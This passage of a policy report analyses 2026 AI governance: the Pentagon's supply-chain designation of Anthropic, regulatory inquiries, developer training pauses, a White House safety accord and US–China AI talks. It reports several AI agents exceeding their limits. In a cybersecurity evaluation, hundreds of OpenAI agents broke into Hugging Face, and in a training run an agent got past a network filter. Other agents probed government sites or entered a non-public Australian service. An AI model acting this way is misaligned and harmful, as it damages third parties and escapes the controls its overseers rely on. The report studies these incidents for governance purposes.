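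The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the 2018 law also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read this to include restrictions built in openly and for good reasons, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would make Claude refuse tasks the contract allowed. Henderson replied that honest enforcement of stated restrictions was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, carried by Formosa Deportiva.

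The two rulings are largely compatible, because one statute requires a hostile motive and the other, on the majority's reading, does not. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that retaliation drove the government's actions, while the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim against a designation that Hegseth made on the same day, after the same dispute.

Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). This probably overstates the ruling, because the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute. Still, every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider that a disagreement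 over those refusals could get it excluded.

By early December, the full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are some evidence for the forecast, but it also depends on how often the court let such rulings stand.

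### What the designation changed

The surviving designation is much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still buy it. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the government's lawyers had already conceded in the California case that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, which Hegseth's announcement had appeared to forbid.

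Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Lin noted that officials were discussing joint work on Mythos within weeks of the designation, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports at the time. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through a government cloud service. The service can also handle data covered by American arms-export rules.

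The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Those categories are much wider than the two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on keeping, according to the undisputed facts in the California case.

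Anthropic told the court that the full bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and that over a hundred corporate customers had contacted it about their concerns. In November, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin had suspended the widest ban within a month, so the flotation does not prove that the bans were harmless.

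The threat also failed to change Anthropic's position, perhaps partly because giving way would have damaged its reputation for caution. OpenAI gained more directly, announcing a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In July, OpenAI said that its own defence contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted nearly the same limits from OpenAI, that supports Lin's view that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. But similar wording can impose different obligations. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

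### Inquiries after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day as METR's review. It also paused some of its training. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September, seven to eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate committee can demand documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary, but it cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. Its main power over a developer is publicity,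 and OpenAI had already published many of the embarrassing details.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers. It can compel companies to provide information and can take legal action to stop unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The disclosure may still have widened the inquiry or made it more urgent.

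California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, four months after the July break-in. OpenAI called the suit unfair. The suit may be a response to the break-in, since the agents escaped during a test, but it could also have grown out of older complaints. Unlike a Senate committee, the attorney general can ask a judge for an order that binds the company.

The European Commission can go further without first going to court. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over information, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Requests for information belong to the first stage,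 assess and warn, but the Commission can also fine a company that ignores one or answers it misleadingly.

### OpenAI and Cursor

AI developers can also act against one another, with much less legal justification than a government needs. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor is a popular AI coding tool, and SpaceX develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a product owned by a direct competitor.

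OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, which gave Cursor's users 76 days to prepare. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's customers got no notice. The planned cut-off fits the second stage, in which a party withholds what it supplies. A change in Cursor's ownership triggered it, as Cursor's technology had not suddenly become more dangerous. Cursor could turn to other suppliers, so the harm would depend on how much its users valued OpenAI's models in particular. The two companies could also keep negotiating until the cut-off.

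Commercial cut-offs of this kind can still matter to governments. If each leading developer supplies only its own products and allies, a business that depends on one model can lose access because of a takeover it wasn't involved in. That would give foreign governments another reason to want their own models, even if the US government had no role in the cut-off.

### How legal steps differ from trade steps

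A government needs grounds for both kinds of measure, but courts usually examine the grounds for punishing a domestic company more closely. The Pentagon had to show that Anthropic's conduct met a statutory definition and produce a record, and its case weakened once a judge could compare the memo with the emails. The officials who wrote November's chip rule have not so far faced a similar test of their motives.

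In the Anthropic dispute, the government imposed its bans within three days and the company won temporary relief 17 days after suing, but the central question was still open more than nine months after the ultimatum. By contrast, Anthropic got Fable 5 back in under three weeks by negotiating. A developer whose products may be outdated in a year has good reason to settle, even if it expects to win in court. This gives officials more influence over developers than the law formally does.

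The possibility of appeal also makes legal measures poor signals to a foreign rival. A president can suspend a tariff in return for a concession but cannot promise how an independent court will rule. That independence can also protect a company from an angry official, as the California injunction did.

A state has more legal power over its own developers than over foreign ones. American authorities can question OpenAI's staff, inspect its records and sue it at home. They have far less power over Moonshot, whose staff and records are mostly in China and whose Kimi K3 weights are already public. But domestic companies can also defend themselves better. Lin suggested that Congress had left the usual procedural protections out of section 3252 because most hostile suppliers would be foreigners without a constitutional right to them. Foreign companies can sue, but they may gain less by winning.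 In 2026, the Washington appeals court found procedural errors in a designation of the Chinese sensor maker Hesai but left the designation in force while the government reconsidered it.

These cases are evidence against the simple claim that governments in an AI race will shield their own developers. The president does shield them in the *AI 2027* scenario, and officials in RAND's European exercises leaned toward doing the same. But the Pentagon did nearly the opposite when it gave an American company a label meant mainly for hostile foreign suppliers, while the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek.

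But the Pentagon still had American AI after it gave up Claude, because OpenAI was ready to supply a replacement. The government also kept access to Mythos through other agencies. Officials may care more about keeping the capability than about protecting any particular company, and a country with several strong developers can punish one of them without losing the capability. If one American developer pulled far ahead, as in *AI 2027*, the government would lose much more by excluding that company, and the company would have less reason to fear the threat of exclusion.

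## Pauses, mutual pledges and the US–China channel

On 29 September 2026, four days after it lost to the Pentagon in the Washington appeals court, Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the same administration. By then, developers had stopped some training and promised to give outside evaluators access, and the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI. How far such steps reduce tension depends on whether rivals match them and whether outsiders can detect broken promises.

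### A pause that depends on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safety conditions under which the company develops and releases models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Hegseth issued his ultimatum to Anthropic on the day the new policy took effect. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the policy was a comprehensive rewrite and the ultimatum concerned military use.

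Anthropic's condition addresses the main objection to pausing alone, that a careful developer may fall behind a careless one. But if two developers with this policy are level, neither has a lead, so neither has to pause. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams are most tempted to cut corners when they are level. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, level firms keep to the safe speed together, which Anthropic's condition does not require.

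A developer also has to guess how far ahead it is, because it can see the models its rivals have released but not the ones they are testing. Outsiders know even less, so they would struggle to prove that Anthropic had a significant lead and should have paused.

### What the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results.

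| Developer | What it stopped | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | After several weeks, for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, from late September | No end announced by early October, as far as press reports show |
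| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

The main sources for the summer pauses are the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pauses followed failures in the companies' own systems, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they served more to fix those failures than to make concessions to a competitor.

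Press accounts of the September pause disagree about its cause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, reporting that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

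Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has released GPT-6.1 Astra but not whether it has stopped a training run, so a rival that wanted to respond to the pauses had to take OpenAI's word that training had stopped.

### Whether rivals took the lead

No competitor is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but it came after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

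Other developers kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, both before OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, too soon after the announcement to be a response to it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon five days after news of the September pause, and must have trained most of it earlier. On this evidence, rivals neither matched the pauses nor sped up because of them, though a decision to speed up could take months to show in a release.

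The pauses also did not clearly weaken OpenAI's competitive position. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. On 7 September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the same score on its index, 53 points. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, scored 58. OpenAI had therefore lost its share of the lead on that index before the late-September pause, which looks like the usual pattern of competitors overtaking one another. The August pause may have contributed a little, but Anthropic had also stopped some of its own training.

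Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier. A two-week pause that stopped all progress at the frontier would have closed about 15 per cent of that gap, and OpenAI's pause stopped only some of its training. A complete six-month halt would last twice as long as the gap. The record of 2026 is therefore evidence against the claim that any pause gives a rival the lead, but it offers little evidence about the long, general pause that some campaigners want.

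### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each developer, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, but the other two need partners.

Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, used the same phrase as Altman, but employees cannot bind their companies.

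Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without any agreement. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so if it believed it would lose its lead, which is the situation Amodei's proposal is meant to address.

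OpenAI matched the least demanding of the three steps. Evaluators may embarrass a company, but they do not slow it down by themselves. They could still make a slowdown possible later by revealing internal progress before a release, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. They could also have confirmed the summer's pauses, given access to the list of training runs and the right to publish their findings without the company's approval. An agreement among competitors to slow down might breach competition law, and the FTC was already investigating several of them.

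### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September committed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI. It is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

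None of the accord's reported terms limits how fast a company may train models. Meta signed it two weeks after Zuckerberg played down the need for a slowdown, which suggests that signing did not mean agreeing to one. The six audits could measure different things unless the auditors all apply the same published standard. If they do, and if they report failures to someone other than the company paying them, the accord could still help with restraint later.

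No Chinese developer signed the accord, so it contains no promises to Beijing about American models and requires none about Chinese models. Such promises were left to the US and Chinese governments.

### Two official texts

Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit in Beijing to begin government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration. The results came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, when the White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September and China issued a statement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both.

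| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The two sides agreed on the substance, though there is little of it, and disagreed mostly about what to call the technology. The White House announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and China kept writing "AI" in its own text. The difference is harmless as long as Washington uses the new term to mean AI in general, but the two governments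 would need a shared definition before either could say which systems an alert has to cover.

China and the United States also describe the purpose of the talks differently. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" to global governance of AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

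### Has the dialogue met?

The US–China AI dialogue has met at least once. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it. Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, calls the November talks the first, but China's commerce ministry said that a first session took place during trade consultations from 20 to 23 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also wrote on 24 September that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The word "next" in both official texts supports this account.

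It is less clear whether the channel under He and Bessent met again in November. On 17 November, with the leaders about to meet in Shenzhen, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No report of a second session seems to have appeared by the end of the month. The leaders' conversation on 19 November may have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected in September.

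The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, which helps because Bessent and He meet often and can exchange concessions. But Bessent's Treasury also helped draft the November rule on chips and rented computing power, and if the trade truce lapses in January, the AI talks could lapse too. Trade officials are also not the obvious people to contact urgently about a cyberattack.

### What the channel would carry

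Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September he had mentioned protocols for handling agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to terrorists and other non-state groups. These are American expectations, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list pre-release testing.

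Nobody has published a threshold for an alert, said who would staff the channel or explained what should happen after a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised the question of thresholds the day after the announcement, and it was still unanswered in mid-November. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

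The Hugging Face break-in shows how that might happen. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had nothing to report for a week after the attack ended, and Beijing could reasonably have suspected American intelligence. Governments can share only what they know, so a channel between them depends on developers finding their own accidents quickly and telling officials.

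A prompt alert might still not persuade anyone, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' activity logs, and OpenAI and Washington might not want to hand those over. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Doing so would be useful practice for sharing logs later.

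The channel also leaves out third countries. OpenAI has said one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June. Australia would learn nothing about such an incident from a US–China arrangement.

Even a crude channel is better than none. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a link to Beijing in place before a crisis, and the US and Chinese governments have at least agreed that there should be one.

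### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The two governments described the AI outcome of the 19 November meeting differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had made a similar appeal at the White House in September. Vladimir Putin, who met both leaders that day, said all three broadly agreed on paying attention to security threats from AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

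Bessent was more specific the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The claim therefore rests on an American minister's account of a conversation, although Xi's reported words about human control are consistent with it.

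The wording leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. Bessent also said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, a much wider promise. Unlike the narrower version, it would cover a warship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Meanwhile, both armed forces have reasons to want less human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its opponents can. In September, Hegseth announced a new US command for autonomous warfare.

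The principle is also close to one of the limits for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic nine months earlier. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rule. But refusing the limit in a contract may make it hard for the government to convince a rival that it will observe that limit in a war.

### Arguments over restraint

Trump and Bessent both support talks with China and oppose slowing down. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump's summary after the summit, "whoever wins SI wins", and his support for "joint guardrails". Bessent argues that American developers have to stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. Dangerous open-weight models exist, and defenders may need better ones. But Bessent's claim that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models is false, because OpenAI's agents broke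 into Hugging Face. A lead also doesn't protect against accidents caused by the leader's own systems, and such accidents led to the pauses.

Mistrust is a stronger objection to restraint. After the September talks, Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators on the same diplomacy believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each side takes the other's interest in talking as a sign of weakness, an offer to slow down may encourage the rival to press on.

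The case for restraint is strongest for steps that would leave a country or company little worse off even if its rival did nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work for weeks without an obvious loss of position, and an incident channel would not weaken either country's programme. But the safety of a long pause depends on whether the rival also stops and on how soon anyone would notice if it did not. In VOA's report, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calls for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence. An American law could bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it would need a Chinese counterpart and inspections that neither government has offered.

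The table sets out what would make each promise possible to check.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pauses training | Records of computing power and training runs | Embedded evaluators, cloud suppliers |
| A developer admits evaluators | Proof that they see every major system and can publish freely | The evaluators themselves |
| Companies follow the White House accord | Audits to a common standard, with failures reported | Auditors and the official in charge |
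| Governments report AI incidents | An agreed threshold, regular drills, logs attached to alerts | The other government, from attacks it detects itself |
| People take part in military decisions | Records of who approved what, with how much time and information | Almost nobody outside the armed forces |

The military promise would be the hardest to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a weapon that waits for human approval and one that does not may be a software setting that an operator can change in seconds. Even accurate records might not show how much judgment a person exercised. An officer who approves 120 AI-recommended strikes in an hour has an average of 30 seconds for each, but would count as involved in all of them.
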